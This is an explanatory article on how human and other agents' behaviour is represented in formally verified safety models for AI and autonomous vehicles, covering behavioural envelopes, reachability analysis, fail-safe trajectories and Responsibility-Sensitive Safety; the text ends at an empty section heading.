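# Modelling Humans and Other Agents in Formally Verified World Models

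## How people and other agents enter a safety proof

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system will stay within stated limits, or a proven upper bound on the probability that it won't. Chip designers use such proofs routinely, aircraft engineers use them for flight controllers, and some researchers want the same kind of assurance for advanced AI. Each proof is about a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings. A flight controller's surroundings are mostly air and metal, so the model can draw on physics. A self-driving car or a household robot works among people, and whether it does harm depends partly on what they do. The model must therefore also specify what a pedestrian, a patient, a company or an attacker may do.

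### A guarantee relative to a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an architecture with three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how a system's actions and everything else in its surroundings change the state of the world. The *safety specification* formally states which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* proves or bounds how far the system meets the specification within the world model. For a robot that carries hot drinks, the world model would cover the robot's movements, the floor and the people in the room. The specification might be that no hot liquid touches anyone, and the verifier would bound the probability of a scald. Without a world model, the verifier could check only how the robot's outputs relate to its inputs, not whether they lead to a scald.

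An appendix to the paper gives the formal version. A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes. A specification *ψ* assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy *π* (the rule by which a system chooses its actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or bounds *ψ(π, m)*, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range. Because the result depends on *m*, the same policy can pass under one model of human behaviour and fail under another.

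Formal verification had this structure before anyone applied it to advanced AI. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. The verifier outputs yes or no, and a "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks the property. Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes this as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that in environment E the system M has property P. Including E makes the assumptions about the environment explicit.

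Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, state that a guarantee that holds in a model also holds for the real system if the assumptions linking the model to that particular deployment are true. If one of those assumptions is false, the proof is still mathematically valid, but nobody can rely on it for the real system.

### Ways to write a person into the model

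When a delivery robot meets a pedestrian on a pavement, the simplest way to model the pedestrian is to list what she might do, without probabilities. Computer scientists call this *nondeterminism*, which is distinct from randomness. Dalrymple and colleagues explain in a footnote that the model gives a set of possible behaviours for each human, and the verifier must validate the specification for every combination in the set. The set of behaviours a proof covers is its *behavioural envelope*, and the specification must hold for every behaviour in it. In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, the cars' control choices are nondeterministic in this sense, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks a proof that cars following the rules do not collide along the direction of travel. Such a proof needs no data on how often drivers make each choice, but it guarantees nothing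 if a driver does something even slightly outside the envelope.

A safety proof also depends on who moves first. A robot that sees a pedestrian step left can steer right, but if it has to commit before she moves, neither direction may be safe. Formally, the two cases differ only in whether "for every move of the pedestrian" comes before or after "there is an action of the robot". Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, study software that screens the actions proposed by language-model agents. Their definition of safety requires that for every proposal there is some intervention that is safe against every later disturbance, so the intervention has to be chosen before the disturbance is known. A modeller who gives the robot information it will not have in time can prove something false about the real robot.

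A *behavioural model* attaches probabilities to what a person will do. The proof then bounds the probability of harm by a small number ε, and rare behaviour counts for less than ordinary behaviour. But a claim about rare harm depends on the least common behaviours, for which data are scarce. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, note that safety-critical events take up a rapidly shrinking share of the data as traffic situations become more complex. Large networks trained on recordings also pose a problem because, according to an article from the University of York, they often leave operating assumptions and uncertainty bounds outside the model, in which case a verifier may have no written version of these to work with.

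Some methods combine a set with a probability that somebody will leave it. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), a predictor forecasts where nearby people will walk, and a statistical procedure called conformal prediction draws a region around each forecast. The procedure compares past forecasts with what people actually did and sizes the region so that it misses the true path no more often than a rate the user picks. The robot then plans around the regions. This guarantee is useful as long as the people near the robot behave like the people in the data. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) points out that they may not, because other agents change their motion in response to the robot's.

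Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition covers all of these because their world model returns a *set* of distributions. If the set has more than one member, it is called an *ambiguity set*, and the probabilistic guarantee must hold for every distribution in it. With only one member, the model is an ordinary probabilistic model. A modeller who doesn't know exactly how often pedestrians run can therefore include distributions with different rates.

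A modeller can also describe the other agent as a player with goals, and derive its behaviour from them. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats an AI and a human as two players in a game with the same reward. Only the human knows what the reward is, so the AI has to learn it from what the human does. An attacker on a computer system is also a player, but with opposite aims, and the world model then includes a threat model that lists what the attacker can and cannot do. A model based on goals can predict behaviour in situations nobody has recorded, but the modeller must get the goals right first. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even unlimited data usually fails to single out one reward function that explains a person's behaviour, and that the learning methods are very sensitive to assumptions about how behaviour relates to preferences.

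### When behaviour leaves the envelope

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part architecture has not solved the safety problem but only "moved it around a bit", because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. He is right that the problem has moved, and at least for behaviour, we can write down how much of it has moved.

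Call ε the bound on harm that the verifier has proved for every behaviour inside the envelope, and δ the probability that somebody's behaviour leaves the envelope. Harm can happen while everyone stays inside, and the proof caps the probability of that at ε. Or it can happen when someone has gone outside, and the probability of that cannot exceed δ, since an exit together with harm is never likelier than an exit. So:

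P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

Suppose the proof bounds the probability of failure at one in a billion, and people leave the envelope in one case in a thousand. The two add up to 0.001000001, and almost all of that is δ, the probability that people leave the envelope. Tightening the proved bound to one in a trillion would lower the total by only about one part in a million, so the useful work left is on δ.

The sum is an upper bound, and most exits may be harmless. A driver who brakes harder than the model allows does no damage if nobody is close behind. If one exit in a hundred led to harm, the real rate would be nearer one in 100,000, which is still ten thousand times the proved bound. The one-in-a-hundred figure would have to come from crash records or experiments, because the proof does not cover behaviour outside the envelope.

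Estimating δ takes a lot of data. If observers watch *m* independent cases and see no exit, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the exit rate is below roughly 3/*m*. Supporting a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion cases without an exit, all under deployment conditions. The guarantee also weakens over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has a chance of at most δ of being wrong at each step, a policy with a proof for *n* steps will meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)^*n*. If δ is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 37 per cent after a thousand steps, and it falls towards zero as the steps continue. They suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before the next one, which keeps *n* small.

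It may also be impossible to estimate δ. If the modeller never thought of children on scooters, modelling the listed behaviours more carefully will not reveal how often they appear. Ma and colleagues make the general point that better calibration cannot recover a hazard that the model's hypotheses leave out.

Checking the assumptions while the system runs partly solves this problem. Seshia and colleagues propose designing systems around assumptions that the system itself can monitor efficiently, and Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup controller that takes over when observations contradict the world model. For a car at speed, that controller must do more than switch the system off. With both in place, δ needs to cover only the exits that the monitor misses or that the backup cannot handle in time.

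### Soundness against usefulness

The other way to shrink δ is to make the envelope bigger. A *sound* or *conservative* model includes everything that can really happen, though it may also include things that cannot, and for a sound model of behaviour δ is zero. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives this as its main answer to the complaint that a model never matches the world exactly. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without being exact, and a safety proof needs the model to be correct. So the model of the pedestrian only has to include the path she takes among those it allows, and does not have to predict which one.

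If a proof allows a pedestrian to do anything a human body can do, her *reachable set* (the places she could be after a given time) may be so large that a robot on a narrow pavement has no movement that passes. A *vacuous guarantee* is true but useless, because a system can satisfy it only by doing almost nothing. Zhong and Zhu use separate certificates for staying safe and finishing the task because a system can stay safe by stalling. Seshia and colleagues expect that, in dense city traffic, overly broad environment models will produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) studies a car that must avoid a pedestrian and has a *shield*, a filter that blocks unsafe actions. It reports that worst-case guarantees can make the controller overly conservative, and it instead uses a probabilistic shield, which gives a weaker guarantee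 but lets the car drive.

Zhong and Zhu also prove that a model can become useless when it leaves out an agent's history. Suppose a robot could easily handle a driver who has signalled left, and could just as easily handle one who has signalled right. If its model drops the signals and keeps only "a driver who may turn either way", the model is still sound because it covers both turns, but there may no longer be a single response that is safe against both. Zhong and Zhu's result concerns AI agents with different histories, and the loss can be total. In one construction with only two histories and two possible proposals, every state that was safe with the history included stops being provably safe without it. This suggests that some conservatism comes from discarding information that people freely give, and that a modeller could reduce it by keeping that information, without ruling out any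 real behaviour.

Dalrymple and colleagues find it "dubious" that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, and remark that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They propose using nondeterministic models, which specify a set of permitted behaviours, because that set stays readable even when the people it describes are unpredictable. They also expect a single system to combine rigorous models of engineered parts, such as sensors, with weaker models of its dealings with the social domain.

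This seems sensible, but nondeterminism solves only the problem of readability. Anyone can understand the rule "pedestrians walk no faster than two metres per second", but some pedestrians may walk faster, and setting a higher limit brings back the stalled robot. Dalrymple and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form no human auditor could check, and they themselves doubt that a model of people can be both accurate and interpretable. AI systems able to model and exploit human psychology, which commenters debate under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, pose an even harder problem.

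### Is behaviour the weakest link?

The inequality extends to other assumptions in the obvious way. Sensors can miss things and software can fail, so a fuller version adds a term for each:

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ(behaviour) + δ(sensing) + δ(software)

The largest term dominates the sum. For systems that operate among people, that term is arguably human behaviour, in which case a guarantee can be no better than its model of humans.

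Human behaviour is harder to model in a safety proof than materials are. By the figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought failures below 0.4 per cent per decade. Critics and defenders of verification disagree about how far such theory reaches. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* denies that physics, chemistry or biology has a complete set of symbolic rules, and a commenter replied that fundamental physics has one for everything in ordinary human experience. Human behaviour has no comparable body of laws. It is also harder to add a safety margin for behaviour. An engineer can make a beam thicker, but a system that allows for a wider range of human actions may come to a halt. People also react to what the system does. Ma and colleagues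 observe that at an unprotected left turn, waiting, creeping forward and accelerating each change what the other road users do. Planning software can make modelling errors worse, because optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes this risk for world models in general. A small mistake about how readily drivers yield could then become the basis of the chosen plan.

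There are also good reasons to doubt the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that nobody can assure the accuracy of a world model that a learned perception system builds from camera and lidar data, and that a safety monitor relying on that model has the same weakness. If a car never detects a pedestrian, even a generous envelope for pedestrians won't help. Software proofs have gaps too. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. And for some tasks behaviour is easy to bound, for example in a warehouse where a locked gate keeps people out.

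The literature on assumptions does not settle which of these views is right. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime monitoring. Explicit assumptions about human behaviour were among the rarer kinds, at under 6 per cent of the labels they assigned, partly because the survey excluded research on human interaction. Sensing and perception together made up only 8.5 per cent, and Li and colleagues consider those assumptions underspecified even where safety depends on them. How often researchers write an assumption down is also a poor guide to how often it fails. To find out whether behaviour is the weakest link, someone would need to measure how often people act outside the modelled behaviour and how often sensors and software fail in the same system. The answer may well differ between a motorway, a hospital ward and a market of competing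 firms.

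## Proofs against every physically possible behaviour

Nobody can be sure where a pedestrian will walk next, but her body limits how far she can get in a second. Worst-case verification relies almost entirely on such physical limits. The behavioural envelope contains every movement her body could make, however reckless. The modeller bounds her speed and acceleration, the verifier computes her reachable set from those bounds, and the system may act only if it stays out of that set or can stop before the set reaches it.

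### From a running speed to a driving speed

If the modeller knows only that a person moves no faster than *w*, then after *t* seconds the person could be anywhere within a circle of radius *w* × *t* around her starting point. A limit *a* on her acceleration shrinks this region, because someone walking briskly north can't be heading south a tenth of a second later. She must also be within ½*at*² of where she would have been at constant velocity.

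For vehicles, the exact reachable set usually takes too long to compute while the car is driving. In the doctoral thesis *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Technical University of Munich), Pek (2020) therefore computes a larger set that certainly contains the exact one. Using the larger set keeps the model sound but may make the car too cautious.

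Suppose a car brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s, and a person stands 2 m from its path. She can run at 2.5 m/s, so she could be in front of the car in 0.8 s. The car spends 0.5 s of that reacting and has 0.3 s left to brake, which takes 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 m/s off its speed. To be at rest when she arrives, it can't be driving faster than 2.1 m/s, or about 7.5 km/h, which is a very brisk walking pace. For a person at distance *d* who can run at speed *w*, the rule is:

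*v* ≤ 7 × (*d*/*w* − 0.5)

| Distance from the car's path | Person moves at up to 1.5 m/s | Up to 2.5 m/s | Up to 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.2 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| 2 m | 5.8 m/s | 2.1 m/s | 0 |
| 4 m | 15.2 m/s | 7.7 m/s | 2.1 m/s |

These limits apply as the car draws level with her. A car 20 m away could drive at about 11 m/s (40 km/h), since it could stop before reaching any point she might have run to by then, but it would have to slow down as it approached. Speeding past her doesn't help, because she could start running when the car is too close to stop and too far away to get clear before she reaches its path.

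A zero in the table means that no speed passes. Someone 1 m from the path who can run at 2.5 m/s gets there in 0.4 s, before the brakes engage. People on city pavements are that close to traffic all day, so the proof would keep the car off most city streets, which makes the guarantee vacuous. A speed of 2.5 m/s is only a jog, and many adults can run at 5 m/s once they have got going, so covering everything physically possible would mean using the right-hand column.

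### The same problem as a game

The calculation above tests whether one fixed plan, braking at once, works against everything the person might do. A real car keeps sensing the person and can respond to what she has done so far. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* allows for this by treating the encounter as a game in which the system picks its controls to minimise danger and the other agent picks hers to maximise it.

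Let *x* be the state (everyone's positions and speeds), and let *g*(*x*) measure danger, with a positive value meaning a collision. The *value function* is the worst danger that ever occurs if both sides play as well as they can:

*V*(*x*) = min over the system's strategies, max over the other agent's strategies, of the highest *g* reached along the way

If *V*(*x*) is zero or less, the system can stay safe whatever the other agent does. If it is positive, the other agent can force a collision, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) illustrates this with a car driving towards stationary traffic. Accelerating causes no immediate crash but may take the car to a state from which braking can't prevent one. For example, a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 28.6 m to stop, ignoring any delay. If we measure danger as minus the gap to the queue, *V*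 is −11.4 at a gap of 40 m and +3.6 at a gap of 25 m, so at 25 m the car can no longer avoid a collision.

Solvers find *V* by working backwards from the end of a time horizon, using the equation

max { *g* − *V*,  ∂*V*/∂*t* + min_*u* max_*d* ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *u*, *d*) } = 0

where *u* is the system's control, *d* is the other agent's, and *f* gives the resulting motion. The *g* − *V* part ensures that *V* is never lower than the danger already present. The rest describes how *V* changes as the system pushes it down and the other agent pushes it up. In the pedestrian example, her best move is to run straight for the car's path and the car's best reply is to brake at once, so the 2.1 m/s limit is a point on the boundary between states that are safe and states that aren't. The reaction delay has to be part of the state, or the solver will credit the car with braking it can't do.

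Bajcsy and Fisac call the opponent a "virtual" adversary. The modeller uses it because a system that is safe against the most damaging behaviour is safe against all the others, not because the modeller believes that pedestrians want to be hit. Bajcsy and Fisac add that the assurance holds only within an *operational design domain*, a written list of conditions and limits. In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, it limits each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack.

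A *safety filter* can use the value function *V* to let any software drive the car, overruling it only when its next action would lead to a state where *V* is positive. The drawback is the amount of computation *V* requires. A solver that stores *V* on a grid with 100 points per variable needs a million points for three variables and a trillion for six, and two cars at a junction already have more than six. Bajcsy and Fisac point to methods that use neural networks to approximate *V* in larger problems. A network can be wrong about some states, so somebody has to bound its errors before the result counts as a proof.

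### Robots that freeze

Crowds are much harder to handle than a single pedestrian. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot's surroundings become so complicated that its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, notes that a feasible path typically exists when this happens.

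Trautman and Krause concluded that neither the robot's predictions of individual people nor the uncertainty in those predictions had much to do with freezing. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, describes how uncertainty "explodes" when a planner models each person independently. Other researchers had tried to contain this uncertainty by predicting individuals better.

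Suppose four people are walking abreast down a corridor towards a robot, half a metre apart, and the robot predicts perfectly how each would walk if it were not there. Even with no uncertainty, it finds no gap wide enough to pass through. In reality two of them would move apart as the robot approached, but its model leaves out how people respond to it, so the robot never predicts that gap. More data on how each person walks alone won't help.

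Their remedy is to predict the robot and the people together. They call the model *interacting Gaussian processes*. It starts from a separate probability distribution over paths for each person, *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, and for the robot, *r*, and multiplies them by a factor *ψ* that shrinks towards zero when any two paths come close:

*p*(*r*, *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ) ∝ *ψ*(*r*, *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ) × *p*(*r*) × *p*(*h*₁) × … × *p*(*h*ₙ)

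The planner can now choose paths on which the robot goes forward and two people make room, because these paths have a high probability. Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this kind of planner in 488 runs through dense crowds and argue that robots should plan for cooperation.

This works well as navigation, but it gives up worst-case proof. A verifier that allows every possible motion has to include the pedestrian looking at her phone who doesn't step aside. If the robot relies on her making room, its safety depends on how likely she is to do so. A worst-case verifier can't use better crowd predictions, because its sets must include every possible motion. To get the robot moving again without assuming cooperation, the modeller has to shorten the time over which the sets grow or rule out some behaviour.

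### Checking each plan while the car drives

In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) proposed checking an automated car's safety while it drives, and demonstrated this on a car at Carnegie Mellon University. For the behaviours in the model, the car is guaranteed to be safe if the space it occupies never overlaps the space that other road users could occupy. Pek, whose thesis Althoff supervised in Munich, developed the idea further.

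A car usually plans about ten seconds ahead, and in that time the reachable sets of other vehicles grow to cover most of the road. Pek's software therefore checks only the first part of the plan and attaches a *fail-safe trajectory* to it. This is an emergency manoeuvre that avoids every reachable set and leaves the car in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as stopped in a suitable place (not the middle of a junction) or following another vehicle at a safe distance. The car carries out the first part of the plan only once the software has found a fail-safe trajectory.

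The proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill in a safe place. Suppose it has a verified fail-safe trajectory in some planning cycle. If the software finds a new one in the next cycle, the car drives on. Otherwise it follows the old one, which is still safe because the sets used to verify it already contained everything other road users were allowed to do. So the car always has a safe option, even if the main planning software crashes.

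The sets have to cover only the time the car needs to reach safety. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses emergency braking of 4 m/s² as a compromise. Gentler braking takes longer, so the sets grow larger and the car becomes overcautious. Harder braking keeps the sets small but is unpleasant for passengers.

#### Where traffic rules come in

Even over a few seconds, sets based on physics alone are too large. Pek writes that if other road users may follow any trajectory, it is "usually impossible to guarantee safety". He uses articles of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic to remove illegal behaviour from the sets, and only the limits on acceleration come from physics. He assumes that drivers don't reverse in their lane, leave the road or move into a lane for oncoming traffic. They also don't exceed the speed limit by more than a set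 factor or accelerate while the car is overtaking them. He assumes that pedestrians cross the road roughly at right angles, and that drivers keep a safe distance from the car. The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model has a formula for this distance, which *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) checks against recorded traffic.

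The guarantee then becomes what Pek calls *legal safety*, meaning that if a collision happens, somebody else has broken a rule. If the software detects someone breaking a rule, it stops assuming that this person will obey it, but by then the violation has already begun.

In one of Pek's test scenes, recorded in the Munich area, a man looking at his phone walks along the pavement and then suddenly crosses. The software kept the simulated car from hitting him because Pek had already removed the rule against crossing for this pedestrian, in case he stepped out. Pek suggests that a separate prediction module could decide when to remove the rule, and he acknowledges that a fatal accident can occur if the module fails to predict a crossing. The proof then depends on the module correctly predicting who will jaywalk, and the probability of a wrong prediction is part of δ, the chance that someone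 leaves the envelope.

#### Tests and results

Pek carried out 127 runs in a BMW 7-series on a fenced test track over two days in August 2018. The obstacles were foam dummies and simulated vehicles and pedestrians, since using real people was too dangerous. In some runs he used a deliberately bad planner that drove at random speeds, swerved and ignored a dummy in its path. The safety layer braked or steered round the obstacle, and Pek reports that the car stayed safe throughout. In a separate simulation, a driving program trained by reinforcement learning crashed in nine of ten runs without the layer and never crashed with it.

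These results show that the software behaves as proved. To test whether it is too cautious in ordinary traffic, Pek recorded a human driver on a 17 km route between Munich and Unterschleißheim in afternoon traffic. He then ran the software on the recordings, as if the driver's current steering and braking were the plan. On the drive with the most alarms, which took 21 minutes, the software failed to find a new fail-safe trajectory in 101 of 6,157 checks, or 1.6 per cent.

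He judged 47 of these alarms to be justified. In 26 cases the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead, in 18 the sensor data were too uncertain, and in 3 a pedestrian had stepped into the lane. The other 54 were false alarms. Of those, 33 arose because the software didn't yet include right-of-way rules and assumed that other cars might turn across its path. Another 14 came from errors in the numerical solver, and 7 from a single car that pulled into a car park and off the map.

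Pek concludes that the method isn't expected to be overly conservative, and Althoff told Tech Briefs, a trade publication, that simulations based on drives through Munich showed no loss of driving performance. These claims are a little generous. At nearly five checks a second, an alarm rate of 1.6 per cent comes to about five alarms a minute, although many belong to the same incident. The test also used recorded traffic, in which other drivers can't react to the automated car, so it can't show whether repeated braking would disturb the traffic behind it. The figures do show that traffic rules matter a great deal, since one missing group of rules caused a third of all the alarms.

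More recent systems apply the same check to other kinds of driving software. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each driving behaviour available to the car must supply both a planned and a fail-safe trajectory, and a verifier rejects the behaviour if its fail-safe trajectory overlaps the worst-case positions of other road users. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the check to driving decisions made by a large language model. It uses the most likely paths of other vehicles to judge whether a decision would break traffic rules, and reachable sets to decide which states are forbidden. The sets again contain only legal behaviour. Using a language model as the planner doesn't weaken the proof, which never relied on the planner, but the proof still depends on assumptions about other drivers.

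### Bodies and choices

Worst-case proofs work best for people near slow or quickly stopping machines. The same few physical limits hold for nearly everyone, and they change little from year to year. Harm requires contact, and a machine that has stopped is usually harmless. Industrial safety standards use this reasoning to set the distance between a machine and its safeguards. They assume a speed at which a person walks towards the machine, and the designer multiplies it by the machine's stopping time. At a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, a press that stops in half a second needs a sensor at least 0.8 m away, plus an allowance for an outstretched arm. Pek also takes his top speed for pedestrians from an ISO standard.

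Even these limits aren't purely physical, because a worker can run. A walking-speed limit is realistic in a factory because the site can forbid running and lay out the floor to leave no room for it, which a city can't do for its pavements.

The method fails when harm comes through a decision rather than a movement. A trader can order a million shares as easily as one, so after a single step her reachable set contains almost everything. Often there is also no safe fallback equivalent to standing still. Bajcsy and Fisac describe a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot recommends microwaving the food in a bowl, the child may use a metal one, so they suggest that a safety filter should change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. That is sensible if the child listens. But if the envelope contains everything the child could physically do, it includes ignoring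 the advice, so no answer can be proved safe. Silence can't be proved safe either, since the child could microwave a metal bowl anyway.

Bajcsy and Fisac want AI systems to stay safe for "any conceivable human behavior", but they say that how to make models learned from data pessimistic enough without being unduly conservative is an open problem. Any useful bound on what the child will do has to come from knowledge of how children behave, which is more likely to be wrong than a limit on how fast a child can run.

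Where physics doesn't limit behaviour enough, engineers can sometimes build a limit. If a bank caps transfers from an account at £500 a day, the cap applies whether the person using the account is a confused customer or a thief. The verifier can treat the cap much as it treats a person's top running speed, provided that the software enforcing the cap works.

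## Reasonable-behaviour assumptions in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Nobody can control everyone on a public road, where any driver can brake hard or run a red light. Drivers get by because they assume that other people will mostly behave reasonably. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) writes such assumptions as formulas so that engineers can use them in proofs. Its behavioural envelope includes the worst things a reasonable road user might do and excludes unreasonable behaviour.

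### Being in a crash and causing one

Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, developed RSS. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) explain why they can't guarantee zero accidents. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides, has no escape if a neighbour steers into it. The only way to avoid that position is to keep off every road with more than two lanes, which in their words "amounts to staying in the parking lot". A guarantee of never being in an accident would therefore be vacuous.

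Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to guarantee that a car will never *cause* an accident, though it may still be involved in one. The idea comes from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do something that could hurt others. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case, and their answers change as society does. RSS expresses one fixed interpretation mathematically. A car is responsible for an accident if it broke the RSS rules beforehand. A car that follows them should also be careful enough to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

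Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want three things from the interpretation. It should match people's ordinary sense of who is at fault. It should let the car drive normally, which excludes, for example, a rule against changing lane unless everyone else can carry on undisturbed. And engineers must be able to check efficiently that a car complies, which would be impossible if an innocent-looking move could put the car at fault for a crash much later.

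They start from five common-sense rules:

1. Don't run into the back of someone.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, and never take it.
4. Be careful where you can't see well.
5. Avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

The third rule applies, for example, when a driver has a green light but another car is stuck in the junction. The driver has priority but must still brake if there is room. Most of the paper turns these rules into mathematics, and the first is the simplest.

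### The safe following distance

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane, and the front car brakes as hard as the model allows, at *B* m/s². The rear car starts to brake after a response time *ρ*. In the worst case it accelerates at *a* during that time. After that it brakes at *b* or harder until it stops.

If the rear car starts at speed *v*ᵣ, it covers *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² during the response time and reaches a speed of *v*ᵣ + *aρ*. Braking from there takes another (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / 2*b*. The front car, starting at speed *v*_f, stops after *v*_f² / 2*B*. The rear car needs a gap at least as large as the difference:

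*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*_f² / 2*B*

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The formula compares only the two cars' final positions, so the proof must also rule out a crash before they stop. It can because the model assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one (*B* is larger than *b*). If the cars ever have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

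Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s and then brakes at 5 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 15.4 m before it brakes and 99.2 m while braking, or 114.6 m in total. The front car stops in 56.3 m, so the safe distance is about 58 m. The table shows the effect of assuming that the front car brakes harder. The last column is the number of cars that could pass in an hour if each were 5 m long and kept exactly the safe distance.

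| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Safe distance | Time gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 58 m | 1.9 s | about 1,700 |
| 10 m/s² | 70 m | 2.3 s | about 1,450 |
| Unlimited | 115 m | 3.8 s | about 900 |

If there is no limit on how hard other vehicles can brake, a car on a motorway has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already standing still. The stalled robot in the previous section had the same problem.

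Suppose the rear car keeps a gap of 58 m, calculated on the assumption that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but the front car brakes at 10 m/s². The front car stops in 45 m, about 11 m less than the calculation allowed for. The rear car hits it at about 10.6 m/s (38 km/h), even though it followed the rules.

That is the worst case. If the rear car had held its speed during the response time instead of accelerating, it would have hit the front car at only 4 m/s. If it had accelerated but then braked at 6 m/s², rather than the required minimum of 5 m/s², it would have stopped in time. A car's cautious assumptions about its own behaviour can therefore prevent some collisions, or make them less severe, when others break the rules.

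### The proper response and the proof

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation *dangerous* when the gap is smaller than the safe distance. The rear car must then make a *proper response*. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate at more than *a*. After that, it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it is already stopped in a dangerous situation, it must not start moving.

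The proof that this car never hits the one in front is by induction over time. A car sets off only when the situation isn't dangerous, so the claim holds at the start. Suppose it holds at some later moment. If the situation never becomes dangerous again, there is no crash, because two cars have to get closer than the safe distance before they can touch. If it does become dangerous, the gap at that instant equals the safe distance, which by definition leaves enough room for the proper response, whatever the front car does within its limits. Either the gap becomes safe again or the car stops and waits until it is, and the argument repeats from that moment. Pek's induction, in the previous section, has the same structure, with a verified fail-safe trajectory in place of the safe distance.

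A proof that considered all the cars in traffic together would take far more computation, so RSS treats each pair separately. Every other car sets an upper limit on how much the automated car may accelerate, and the automated car obeys the lowest. This works only because the rules never require opposite actions. If a front car also had to speed up when somebody approached fast from behind, a car caught between a tailgater and a braking lorry would have to accelerate and brake at once. Partly to make the proof easier, the basic rules don't require a driver to speed up for a tailgater, though they do forbid her to brake harder than *B* in front of him.

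The safe sideways distance works similarly. It leaves room for two neighbouring cars to drift towards each other during the response time, after which both must stop drifting. A situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which gap became unsafe last. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthwise, so the sideways gap is the last to become unsafe, and the car moving across must stop its sideways movement.

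Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove from this a result they call "utopia", which states that no collisions can occur if all road users, including pedestrians and cyclists, follow the rules. Nobody may brake harder than *B*, and everybody must correctly perceive whatever is in view and be able to brake at *b* within the response time. They don't expect this to happen on real roads, and they call it naive to claim that an automated car among human drivers will never be in an accident. They use the theorem to support their definitions, since rules that allowed crashes even when everyone obeyed them would be a poor account of careful driving.

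Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that an accident may have no clear culprit under the fourth rule, which covers limited visibility. For example, a car is following another at a safe distance when the one in front swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The follower, with traffic on both sides, hits the stationary vehicle. It has broken no rule, because RSS allows the assumption that the driver ahead is reacting properly to whatever is hidden in front of him. The swerving driver did break a rule but isn't part of the collision. Without the assumption, the follower would need a gap of about 45 m at 30 m/s even if it could brake at 10 m/s², and they note that ordinary motorway drivers keep much less.

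### What each car assumes about the others

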